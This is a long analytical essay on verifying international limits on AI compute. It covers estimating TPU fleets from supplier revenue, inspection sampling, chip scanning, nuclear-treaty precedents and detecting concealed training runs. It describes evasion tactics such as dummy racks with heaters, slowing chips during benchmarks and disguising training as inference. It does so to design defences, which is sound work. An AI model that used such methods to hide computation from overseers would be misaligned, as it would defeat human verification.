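### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Outsiders have no such access, so they have to estimate. Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI starts its estimate from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. That total includes networking chips, but Broadcom executives have told investors that custom accelerators bring in roughly 65 to 70 percent of it, which comes to about $13 billion.

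The next step is to work out how much of that came from Google. For 2024 this was a simple subtraction. Broadcom earned $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom accelerators, and Meta, its other main customer for them, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom. That left roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI compares several estimates:

- If Google's spending on TPUs grew as fast as its total capex, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion.
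- If Google accounted for about 90 percent of Broadcom's custom accelerator revenue, it spent about $12 billion.
- Other analysts' models give between $11 billion and $13 billion.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the capex estimate assumes that TPUs kept the same share of Google's spending, which a verifier would want to check.

Epoch AI then estimates what a chip costs to make by adding up the processor die, memory, packaging and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. For an Ironwood this comes to between $4,600 and $5,500. Google pays more, because Broadcom has to make a profit. Broadcom's gross margin is the share of the price that remains after production costs, so

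price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI assumes a margin between 50 and 65 percent. Its median estimate for the price of an Ironwood chip is $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. Two outside estimates, $12,000 and $13,000, fall within that range, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which is below it.

The number of chips is the spending divided by the price per chip, which depends on which chips Google bought. The same method gives a price of about $4,100 for a Trillium, so $12 billion would buy either 2.9 million Trilliums or a million Ironwoods. Epoch AI estimates the mix for each quarter, relying heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for every input, and reports the median and the range containing 90 percent of the results.

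Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the second and far more than in any quarter of 2025 (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). Their total computing capacity grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its ranges span about a factor of two. If that holds here, the true number of chips could be anywhere from under 600,000 to more than 1.1 million.

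Google's share of Broadcom's sales has also become harder to estimate. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments were growing for Google's TPUs, Anthropic's Ironwoods, and OpenAI's and Meta's own chips. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue that quarter at $16.7 billion. If two-thirds of that revenue still came from custom accelerators, an error of 10 percentage points in Google's share would shift the estimate by more than 90,000 Ironwoods. Broadcom's revenue also excludes any TPUs that Google orders through MediaTek.

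In December 2025, Broadcom CEO Hock Tan revealed that a $10 billion order once attributed to OpenAI was Anthropic's order for TPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is buying about 400,000 of the million or more TPUs it has committed to and renting about 600,000 through Google's cloud. The rented chips should appear in Google's accounts and the purchased ones in Anthropic's, unless a lender owns them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a partnership in which Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone help finance computing for Anthropic and OpenAI, starting with $35 billion for Anthropic. Depending on the terms of such deals, a chip's legal owner may be an investment vehicle rather than a chip designer or AI developer.

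### What one assumption is worth

The table shows how many Ironwood chips Google would get at different margins if each cost $5,000 to make and Google spent $12 billion on them alone.

| Broadcom's gross margin | Price per chip | Chips for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 55% | $11,111 | 1,080,000 |
| 60% | $12,500 | 960,000 |
| 65% | $14,286 | 840,000 |

A 65 percent margin makes each chip 43 percent more expensive than a 50 percent margin does, so the same money buys 30 percent fewer chips, a difference of 360,000. On average, each percentage point of margin changes the count by 24,000 chips, more than twice as many as the secret site holds. If the production cost also varies across Epoch AI's range, the count could be anywhere from 760,000 to 1.3 million.

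The evidence for the margin is mostly what executives have told investors. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to Broadcom's overall margin, which was then around 75 percent. A year later Broadcom was consistently saying they were lower than that. The bank UBS estimated 55 percent. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion that they had fallen to between 45 and 50 percent, and his remarks suggested something like 60 to 65 percent, though he had an interest in making the business sound profitable. A verifier who could read Broadcom's invoices wouldn't need to know the margin, because the invoices give the number of chips.

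### Two revisions in early 2026

Even careful estimates can change substantially. In March 2026, Epoch AI published a correction that cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million. That reduction is larger than the example firm's entire declared fleet.

Epoch AI based its first estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips on Amazon's Project Rainier sites in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite data and Amazon's statements suggested that these sites had about a million chips at the end of 2025. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to judge what share of Anthropic's chips were at the two sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic was using. It put Anthropic's share at 60 to 90 percent, which it calls a rough guess. Then in February 2026, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed".

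The new figure is probably much better, but it comes from Amazon, so a verifier couldn't use it as an independent check on what Amazon declares. It is also unclear whether "landed" means that the chips had been delivered or that they were running, and whether the number refers to the end of December or to early February. A formal declaration would have to specify the chips' status and the date of the count.

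Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates in January after feedback from experts. It assumed that Google switches to new chip generations faster than previously estimated, and it lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5 percent and their total cost by 3 percent, but their computing capacity rose by 36 percent. Chip generations differ greatly in computing capacity per dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, Trillium provides well over twice as much per dollar as the older v5p. If an agreement capped H100-equivalents, a revision like this could put a developer over its cap even if it hadn't bought any more chips.

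### Following the money to the secret site

The example firm could have paid for its 10,240 hidden chips in several ways, and each would look different in its books.

| What the firm does | What its books show | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the chips and books them as research costs or network parts | A payment with no matching accelerators in the register | Tracing suppliers' invoices to the register |
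| Writes off old chips and keeps running them | An ordinary disposal | No buyer, or no certificate of destruction |
| Has another company buy the chips | Nothing, or a payment for some service | Suppliers' records for all their customers |
| Buys the chips and lists them at a declared site | The right cost and the wrong location | Going to look for the racks |

Published capex wouldn't reveal any of these, because the chips would cost only about a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's capex in a single quarter. Published figures can reveal only a very large lie. If the firm had declared 500,000 chips while its suppliers' revenue implied between 840,000 and 1.2 million, it would have had to explain the discrepancy.

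With full access to the books, a verifying body would have a good chance of finding chips that the firm had booked as something else. Write-offs are harder to check, because companies sometimes retire equipment early for good reasons, as Amazon did with some of its servers in 2024. A disposal entry shows that the firm no longer counts the chips as assets, but they could still be running. The verifying body would have to match each write-off with a sale or a destruction that inspectors had witnessed. It could also search the expense accounts for rent and electricity at undeclared addresses. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone for the secret site would cost about $7 million a year.

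If a front company bought the chips, the developer's accounts might not show them. If the developer funded the purchase, perhaps through a loan or an inflated consulting fee, an investigator with enough time might find the payment. But a government that was part of the deception could pay from a secret budget, and the developer's accounts would then be accurate but show no payment for the chips.

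Accountants would have the most trouble detecting chips that the firm listed at a declared site but did not keep there. Every invoice would match an entry in the register, and the register would match the audited total. If the register showed the 160 racks at site 4, the only way to find out that they were missing would be to go there and count.

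## Counting chips inside data centers

Counting chips by hand needs little new technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately, if governments let them into the buildings. Identifying the hardware they are counting is harder, especially when the developer designed it.

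Suppose the example firm registers its 160 secret racks as being at site 4 and puts dummies in their place, made from real cabinets and dead chips from its repair workshop. Anyone who only counts cabinets will find 1,600 racks, the same number as in the register.

### An inspection from notice to follow-up

An inspection starts with a notice to the firm. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The closest legal model for the rest of the timetable is the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which governs "challenge inspections" that one member state can demand of another. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. At a declared site, it then has up to 24 hours to bring the team to the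 perimeter and up to three more hours for a briefing. Under these rules, a developer could have 39 hours' warning, enough to truck in racks from another site.

The notice should therefore also freeze all movements of chips into, out of and between the firm's ten sites. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, imposed similar "pre-inspection restrictions". A freeze would disrupt the firm very little. Each site loses five or six chips a day to ordinary faults, so two days without repairs would leave about 11 extra chips idle out of 102,400.

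Someone has to watch the gates during the freeze. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state starts logging vehicles that leave, and the inspectors take over when they arrive, but nobody may search vehicles entering the site. This suits chemical weapons, where the danger is that someone will remove evidence. A developer with missing chips would want to bring racks in, so chip inspectors would have to check traffic in both directions.

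The firm next hands over a plan of the site that shows every hall, storeroom, workshop and power line. Inspectors walk through the whole building and compare it with the plan. The IAEA goes further and checks nuclear plants during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the same for data centers.

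Inspectors should choose which racks to open only after that. They should draw most of them at random from the register and then find them in the hall, because sampling only the racks on the floor can't reveal that a listed rack is missing. They should also draw a few from the floor, in case the hall contains racks that aren't in the register. Each side could supply half of the random number used for the draw, so that neither controls the result.

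Inspectors disconnect each rack they visit from the outside network, so that a chip elsewhere cannot respond in place of a dead one. They read the identities of all 64 chips, compare them with the registry, and open some of the boards to look for tampering. Inspectors should check every chip in a rack, because the firm could have taken its 10,240 chips from as many different racks. If it did, 64 percent of all racks would be missing one chip, and checking three racks would probably be enough to find a gap.

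Measuring power is a cheap way to check the whole building. If site 4 runs all its chips at full load for a few minutes, it should draw about 102 megawatts, and 160 empty racks would leave it 10 megawatts short. But the firm could install electric heaters in the dummy racks. It could also spread the missing chips evenly across its sites. If meters are off by 1 percent, 1,024 missing chips at each site would go unnoticed, or 10,240 across ten sites, which is as many as the secret site holds. Baker and colleagues mention sensors on each rack as a compromise between cost and precision. Those would narrow the search, though a heater in a dummy rack would still go undetected.

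Before leaving, the inspectors seal anything that should stay in place, check their cameras and give the firm a list of mismatches to explain by a set date. Some mismatches will be typing errors. A dummy rack would justify a full count of the site and larger samples at the other nine sites, however the parties later classify it.

### How many racks to check

If a share f of the racks is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false rack is

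1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the racks are false, each check misses with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss with probability (1 − f)^n. In the example firm's fleet, 160 of the 16,000 racks are false, so f is 1 percent. The chance of catching the firm is 63 percent after 100 checks and reaches 95 percent after 299.

| Share of racks that are false | False racks in the fleet | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
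|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 29 |
| 1% | 160 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2,995 |

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed, because it assumes inspectors might open the same rack twice. For the 1 percent case, the exact number is 296. The size of the fleet hardly matters. If a firm had ten times as many racks and 1 percent of them were false, inspectors would still need about 299 checks. They would need many more if the false share were much smaller.

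Inspectors should divide the sample among the ten sites, with about 30 racks at each, and visit all the sites at the same time. If all 160 dummies are at site 4, they make up a tenth of its racks, and checking 30 racks there has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. A team that visited only one site, chosen at random, would have a 90 percent chance of missing site 4.

The labor is manageable. If two inspectors need an hour for a rack, four pairs can finish a site in a day, and 80 people can inspect the whole fleet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) covers US export controls, whose enforcers have a small budget and must track chips to many scattered buyers. For that setting, Avellar would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk cases and use video tours as a cheaper option, but warns that video is easier to stage and that AI can now fabricate the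 footage. Video could help between visits, but it shouldn't replace them when the company suspected of cheating builds AI.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognize a false rack when they open one. If they recognize only half, they need 598 checks. If false racks fool them every time, inspectors will find none even if they open all 16,000 racks.

It also assumes that the false racks are in the register. In the version of the fraud where the firm never declared the 160 racks at its eleventh site, all 16,000 declared racks are genuine, so f is zero and so is the chance of finding a false rack. The 95 percent applies only to racks in the register, and finding an undeclared hall takes different methods.

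### What a sealed board can hide

Under START I, inspectors could confirm the type of an uncovered missile by looking at and measuring it, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. That worked because a missile's size limits what it can do. Scher and colleagues concede that the outside of a chip reveals much less about its function. When a chip is under a metal lid and a cooling plate, inspectors can't tell by looking whether it works or how fast it is.

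A verifier can buy a merchant chip for comparison, but nobody sells Amazon's Trainium chips. Google and Huawei sell some of their accelerators to outside customers, so a verifier might obtain a TPU or an Ascend, but it couldn't be sure that the developer uses the same version itself.

One substitute is a reference sample. Inspectors at the packaging plant could pull finished chips at random, before the developer touches them, and keep them under both sides' seals. They could later compare a chip from a rack with the sample by weight, X-ray and behavior in tests. This would expose the dead and outdated chips at site 4. It wouldn't expose a feature the developer had built into every chip, because the sample would have it too.

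Benchmark tests, which time a chip as it runs a standard program, are good at catching chips that perform worse than the developer declared. Inspectors could also fill a chip's memory with random data and ask for it back. They should test all the chips in a rack at once, so that the developer can't pass off one good chip's results as those of the others. Benchmarks don't reliably catch chips that perform better than declared, because the developer writes the software and can slow the chips during the test.

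Understating the speed of chips could conceal far more compute than leaving some chips undeclared. If each of the example firm's chips were 50 percent faster than declared, the firm would have the equivalent of 512,000 extra chips, 50 times as many as at its secret site, and counting the chips in every rack would not reveal this.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check whether a designer has falsified a chip's speed. Comparing the chip with known devices gives a rough estimate. For a precise measurement, technicians remove the chip's layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope to see how many operations the circuits can perform per clock cycle. They measure the clock speed separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. A chip that does 500,000 operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles a second performs 10^15 operations a second, as the example firm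 declares. If the scan showed circuits for 750,000 operations per cycle, the firm would have to explain the other 250,000. The firm might still run the clock slowly during the measurement, so inspectors would also need to estimate how fast it can safely run.

Scanning destroys the chip and can be slow, since a modern chip has up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues would speed it up by scanning each layer on a separate copy of the chip. At $12,000 a chip, 100 copies would cost $1.2 million, plus a good deal more for the microscopes. That is affordable once per chip type, but not for every suspicious board. They consider scanning one of the more technically ambitious methods, and nobody has tried it for an AI agreement.

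Suppliers can provide part of the information. The foundry knows the size of the die, and the packaging plant knows how many dies and memory stacks went into each package. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said that changing the design of an existing chip normally takes several rounds of approval, so many people at the manufacturer would know about it. People at TSMC would therefore know about a secret faster version of a TPU. People at SMIC would also know about a secret version of an Ascend, but to report it they would have to inform on their own government.

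The verifying body could also run its own copy of the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that a replica of one pod may be enough. The chips for a full Ironwood pod would cost roughly $110 million, while a single 64-chip cube would cost less than $800,000 and would be enough for most tests of speed and power.

None of these methods is sufficient alone, but they complement each other reasonably well. Inspectors can use benchmarks and reference samples to identify dummy racks in an afternoon. They can use scanning and supplier records to determine what the genuine chip can do, which they need to do only when a new type appears.

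### Data exchanges and counts under the nuclear treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of this routine for missiles. START I combined data exchanges with 12 types of on-site inspection and continuous monitoring of some factories, according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists. Some inspections checked the initial declaration, some checked later updates, and others covered new facilities or suspect sites. A chip agreement would need something like each of these kinds of inspection.

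New START came closer to a chip registry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each side had to put a unique identifier on every missile, launcher and bomber and report when they moved. Inspectors also counted the warheads on a missile, whereas START I had only let them check that the number didn't exceed the maximum for that type. The two sides updated their shared database every six months and could conduct 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Ten of these were short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads.

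Ten missiles a year is a small sample when each side could deploy up to 700 missiles and bombers, the limit given in the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. If one in a hundred had carried extra warheads, ten random counts would have had only about a 10 percent chance of finding one. Both governments accepted this because they also had satellites and spies, and because extra warheads on a few missiles wouldn't have changed the military balance much. Chip inspectors could check a much larger sample, but satellites would help them less.

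Such access can also end quickly. Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026 after its final five-year extension.

### Seals, cameras and factory gates

Visits alone leave long gaps. The IAEA fills such gaps with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Wasil and colleagues propose adopting the seals, which carry unique numbers and show whether anyone has opened them.

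Sealing every rack at the example firm would take 16,000 seals, more than two-thirds of the IAEA's worldwide total. Technicians would also have to break about 55 seals a day to replace faulty chips. It makes more sense to seal things that nobody should touch, such as spare racks, retired equipment and unused doors, and to point cameras at the aisles and loading docks. Data centers already have security cameras, but inspectors would want their own, built to show tampering. Baker and colleagues treat cameras as a supplement because a determined state could probably get around them.

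The best-known example of permanent monitoring comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's plants, according to DTRA, a US defense agency. The Soviet team lived in Magna, Utah, outside a factory that had made rocket motors. The American team was at Votkinsk, where a Soviet factory had made the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and was still allowed to make the larger SS-25. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Americans could patrol the perimeter, watch the exits and inspect departing railcars, but they couldn't go into the factory.

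To tell the two missiles apart, the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage through the wall of the railcar. They declared it ready in February 1990, but the Soviets refused to accept it because they worried about how X-rays would affect the solid fuel and which design details the images would show, according to The Moscow Times' *the curious incident of the cat and the missile*. The two sides then agreed on technical and operating limits that met the Soviet concerns, and the machine was scanning railcars by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The monitoring lasted until May 31, 2001.

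A scanner that measures two dimensions and ignores everything else is a good model for chip inspections. Monitoring the factory gate is a weaker model, because a missile stage leaves by rail, while 64 loose accelerators fit in a suitcase, and 160 suitcases would supply the whole secret site. The US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* of START I lists the equipment for monitoring a gate, including infrared sensors, weight sensors and tape measures. This equipment would catch someone driving out with whole racks. To catch loose chips, guards would have to search people and private cars, which the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't allow.

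### Managed access and its limits

Managed access lets inspectors in under limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a site to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The site can also restrict chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, and can ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to a particular area.

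A site that limits inspectors' access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding anything forbidden, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway. Inspectors may not be citizens of the country that requested the inspection or the country being inspected. As of 2021, no member state had ever requested a challenge inspection, so these rules had not been tested in a real dispute.

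Most of these measures would transfer easily to a data center. The firm could cover its network switches and the racks that inspectors didn't draw for testing, and log off every screen. It could finish its work on the chosen racks and wipe their memory before the tests, so that no model or customer data was left to steal. Thirty racks are less than 2 percent of a site, so little computing time would be lost. The test equipment could be set to report only whether a chip matched its declaration, as a chemical test reports only whether a listed substance is present.

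Developers would still have reasonable objections. Even a brief visit shows how a company cools its machines and arranges its racks, which competitors would like to know. Inspectors could hide a listening device or learn where sabotage would do the most damage. Inspecting Amazon's hardware would also put at risk the secrets of tenants such as Anthropic, whose models run in Amazon's buildings. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political problem for some agreements.

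Counting chips requires very little secret information, so limits like these should answer most of the objections to it. Scanning a chip reveals more, because the microscope records the chip's design. Baker and colleagues point out that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs, which might make disclosure less harmful than it seems, though I doubt that would reassure Google.

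A laboratory in a third country could do the scanning and report only the number of operations per cycle, much as CargoScan reported only two dimensions.

Nuclear arms control offers some evidence that such compromises can work. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker expects AI verification to face secrecy and security concerns, direct costs, and cultural and legal difficulties. He argues that, with substantial preparation, each of these problems could become no harder than one that nuclear negotiators overcame. His argument is about chips with built-in verification features, and most in-house fleets lack such features in a form that a rival would trust. Manual inspections need more access to the buildings, so secrecy is probably a bigger problem for them.

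Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access at sensitive facilities and rely more on automated monitoring. This is probably unavoidable, but it gives a firm somewhere to hide chips. If site 4 were exempt from physical checks, the example firm would put all 160 dummy racks there, and inspectors could open every rack at the other nine sites without finding one. It is therefore much safer to limit what inspectors see inside a rack than to limit which racks they may open.

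## Checking what a shared fleet is used for

Suppose inspectors find all 1,024,000 of the example firm's chips in the racks where the registry lists them. They still don't know what the chips did last month. If the firm put 5 percent of its fleet on a secret training run for 90 days, at 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform

51,200 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

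The secret run would take 14 hours to pass the limit of 10^24 operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and a much smaller share of the fleet could pass it within the 90 days:

| Share of the fleet | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51,200 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 14 hours |
| 1% | 10,240 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 2.8 days |
| 0.1% | 1,024 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 28 days |
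| 0.03% | 320 | 10^24 | 90 days |

A verifier who accounted for 99.9 percent of the fleet's work could therefore still miss a banned run on five racks. A limit of 10^26 would be much easier to check, because the firm would have to use about 3 percent of its fleet to reach it in the same time.

### Why one fleet does many jobs

A company like Google uses accelerators to rank search results, choose advertisements, translate text, answer chatbot users and train new models. Buying separate chips for each job would be inefficient because demand changes too much. People ask fewer questions at night, training runs end, and a new product may suddenly need thousands of chips.

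Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) give the best public description of such a fleet in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, which covers the TPUs that Google runs for its own internal work. They divide that work into training, real-time serving and bulk inference, which means running a finished model on a large batch of data with no user waiting.

Software called a scheduler decides which chips do what. Each job needs a certain number of chips in a certain arrangement, and can't start until all of them are free. The scheduler sometimes interrupts running jobs to make room, and medium-sized jobs have to move most often. It rarely interrupts the largest jobs, which may span several pods and take a long time to restart, or the smallest, which soon finish anyway.

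A rack in a shared fleet could serve users in the afternoon and train an advertising model at night, so an inspector can't learn much about a chip's use from its location. The largest training runs are easier to follow because they tend to stay in one place. They also take up a growing share of Google's fleet.

Wongpanich and colleagues report that jobs of every size had all the chips they needed more than 95 percent of the time. That is very efficient, but at the example firm the remaining 5 percent could still amount to 51,200 chips, as many as the secret run uses. Some idle chips are unavoidable because Google keeps some free for urgent jobs. A verifier who saw only the scheduler's records would have to trust the developer's claim that those chips were idle.

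The paper doesn't give the number of chips or the share that each product uses. One chart compares three groups of jobs labeled only A, B and C. The paper also excludes cloud customers, so it can't show how much of Google's total capacity goes to outsiders. But it does show that Google can sort its internal work by chip type, job size, product area and stage of development. A declaration of use would need much the same data.

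Cloud customers would need to make declarations too. Amazon can report how many chips it rents to Anthropic, but it can't properly explain what Anthropic's programs do, and its contract may forbid it from inspecting them. Anthropic would therefore have to account for the same chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). If Amazon reported 500,000 chips and Anthropic reported 450,000, someone would have to explain the difference.

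### How training differs from other work

A training run repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. The chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model, share those adjustments with each other and update their copies. A finished model needs no such updates to answer questions, and groups of chips serving separate copies of it hardly have to communicate.

Recommendation models, which choose products, videos or advertisements, put a different load on the hardware. They store very large tables with entries for users and items, and look up scattered entries for each prediction. Google added circuits called SparseCores to one TPU generation largely to handle these lookups.

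| Work | Traffic between chips | Main use of memory | Power over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a language model | Heavy in every cycle | The model plus data for updating it | High, with a regular rhythm |
| Serving live users | Heavy only among chips that share one copy of the model | The model and users' recent text | Follows demand |
| Bulk inference | Similar to live serving | Similar to live serving | Steady until the batch ends |
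| Training a recommendation model | Heavy, with many scattered lookups | Very large tables | Regular rhythm, with waits for memory |
| Reinforcement learning | Light for most chips, heavy for the rest | A mixture | A mixture |

Training also needs more memory than serving. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), while serving the model with 16-bit numbers takes 2 bytes. A model with a trillion parameters would need the memory of at least 84 Ironwood chips for training and 11 for serving. An inspector couldn't rely on this difference, because a busy server can fill spare memory with users' text.

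The 11 chips also make it harder to recognize training by its network traffic. They have to exchange data quickly to produce each word, so heavy traffic within a small group is normal for serving. A company that runs advertisements may also retrain its recommendation models daily on new data, in which case it can't honestly declare that a mixed site does no training. The agreement would need to state whether years of daily updates to a model count as one training run. If they do, a recommendation model could eventually exceed 10^24 operations without anyone planning a large run.

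Reinforcement learning makes the distinction much less clear. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference. If 80 percent of the chips in the secret run produced attempts and the rest updated the model, 40,960 of the 51,200 would look like chips serving customers. They would occasionally need a new copy of the model, but a trillion-parameter model takes less than three minutes to send over a single 100-gigabit link.

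Scher and colleagues set a lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models, which is where developers do much of their reinforcement learning. If an agreement counted only the updates to a model, and not the attempts the model learns from, a developer could leave most of the computing out of its declaration without lying. A similar question is whether to count bulk inference, since a large model's answers can become training data for another model.

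### Separate halls and slower links

The simplest arrangement is to train only at designated sites. The example firm could declare four of its ten sites for training and six for everything else. Inspectors could then watch the four training sites most closely, and any large training run at the other six would be a violation. The draft treaty similarly asks parties to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, and it allows closer monitoring of data centers that developers once used for frontier training.

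The firm would lose much of the benefit of a shared fleet. If the six serving sites were busy 70 percent of the time on average, the firm couldn't use about 184,000 chips' worth of idle capacity for training. Recommendation models would have to move to the training sites or get an exemption, and an exemption would give the firm an excuse for training traffic elsewhere. Separating the halls also wouldn't prove what happens in the serving halls, though it would give inspectors a much simpler claim to test.

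Slower links could make that claim harder to violate. The draft allows the treaty's technical body to limit the bandwidth between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data center. Scher and colleagues say that with 2025 methods, chips on slow enough links can run models but can't effectively train them.

As a sensible compromise, the example firm could keep the fast links inside each rack of 64 chips and slow down those between racks. Each rack could still serve a large model. A rack training alone at 40 percent of its peak would need 4.5 days to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft begins to require approval, and 15 months to reach 10^24. It would reach the 10^23 limit for existing models in 45 days, which is uncomfortably short.

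This has to be a physical change, because Google's optical switches can rejoin parts of a pod through software. Inspectors would have to remove or seal the connections between racks. The draft also allows limits on chips' speed, memory bandwidth and number formats, but those would usually depend on software that the developer controls, so they would be much harder to check than a missing cable.

Slow links will also become less effective if developers learn to train with less communication. The draft would ban research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, but the existing methods would still be known. Reinforcement learning already needs little traffic to most of its chips. Slow links are therefore a good way to make cheating harder for a few years, but a permanent agreement would need a better basis.

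### Rerunning a sample of declared work

Developers could keep their shared fleets if they proved what the chips had done. One way to do this is recomputation, in which the developer logs each job and the verifying body reruns a sample of the jobs on machines it trusts. For inference, the verifying body runs the declared model on the recorded question and compares its answer with the recorded one. For training, it starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats the declared steps and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

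The developer would have to commit to the log early so that it couldn't rewrite the entries later. It could send the verifying body a hash of each day's log that evening. The reruns would take place on machines in a room that both sides guard, and only the result of the comparison would leave the room.

Random sampling is effective at catching false log entries. If the firm had disguised its secret run as ordinary serving, 5 percent of the logged chip-time would be false, and 59 samples would have a 95 percent chance of including at least some of it. For a run of 10^24 operations, which is 0.03 percent of the fleet's work, the same chance would require about 9,500 samples. If each sample were one minute's work by one chip, a rack of 64 equally fast chips could rerun them all in two and a half hours. Large training jobs would take longer to check, because the rack would need almost two and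 a half hours to rerun a single minute's work by a full Ironwood pod, even if the job fit in its memory.

Rerunning a computation honestly doesn't always reproduce the original result, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove this variation from inference with little overhead. For training, the verifying body may have to accept small differences and learn how large they normally are. Storing users' questions for later checks also raises a privacy problem, though the developer could keep them in its own building.

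Cheating on training records is harder to rule out. A developer might construct records that look like a training run without doing the work. One defense is to make the developer process its data in an order that nobody could have chosen in advance. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning that generates its data along the way, since there is no fixed dataset to shuffle. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the developer generated the data, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

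A developer could also exaggerate how much computing its legitimate jobs needed, for example by logging repeats of work it did only once. The reruns would still match, and the chips would have time left for something else. The developer could also leave the secret run out of the log. Recomputation only checks jobs that are in the log, so the verifying body also has to measure how busy the chips were.

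### Measuring power and network traffic

A sensor on a power cable can monitor a chip without relying on the chip to report its own activity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. Training was especially easy to recognize when the chip updated the model. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, so cheaper sensors might be good enough.

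They also tested four ways an operator might disguise training as inference. For three of the four, a detector trained on the other disguises caught at least 99 percent of the training. That is an impressive result against an uncooperative operator, but the detector caught less of the training under the fourth disguise, and a real developer would have more time to search for others.

If the 97 percent accuracy carried over to the example firm, the software would still misclassify more than 30,000 chips at any moment. Repeated measurements would remove random errors, but they wouldn't help if the detector always mistook a certain model for something else. The tests also used single chips of a well-known type. A TPU's power patterns could be quite different, and someone would have to record them before a detector could learn them.

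Fewer sensors would be enough if one meter could cover a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare a facility running its declared inference with one that has secretly replaced it with training. Training adds a regular rhythm to the power draw that the modeled inference lacks. Whether a meter can detect this rhythm depends on the size of the training job relative to the other power and noise the meter records.

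That condition is a problem for shared fleets. The five racks that could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days draw 320 kilowatts, about 0.3 percent of the power at one of the example firm's sites. If the site also trains recommendation models, its power draw will already rise and fall regularly. A building-wide meter is therefore most useful in a hall that should do no training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers a harder case for sensors on single chips, in which an operator hides periods of training within declared serving.

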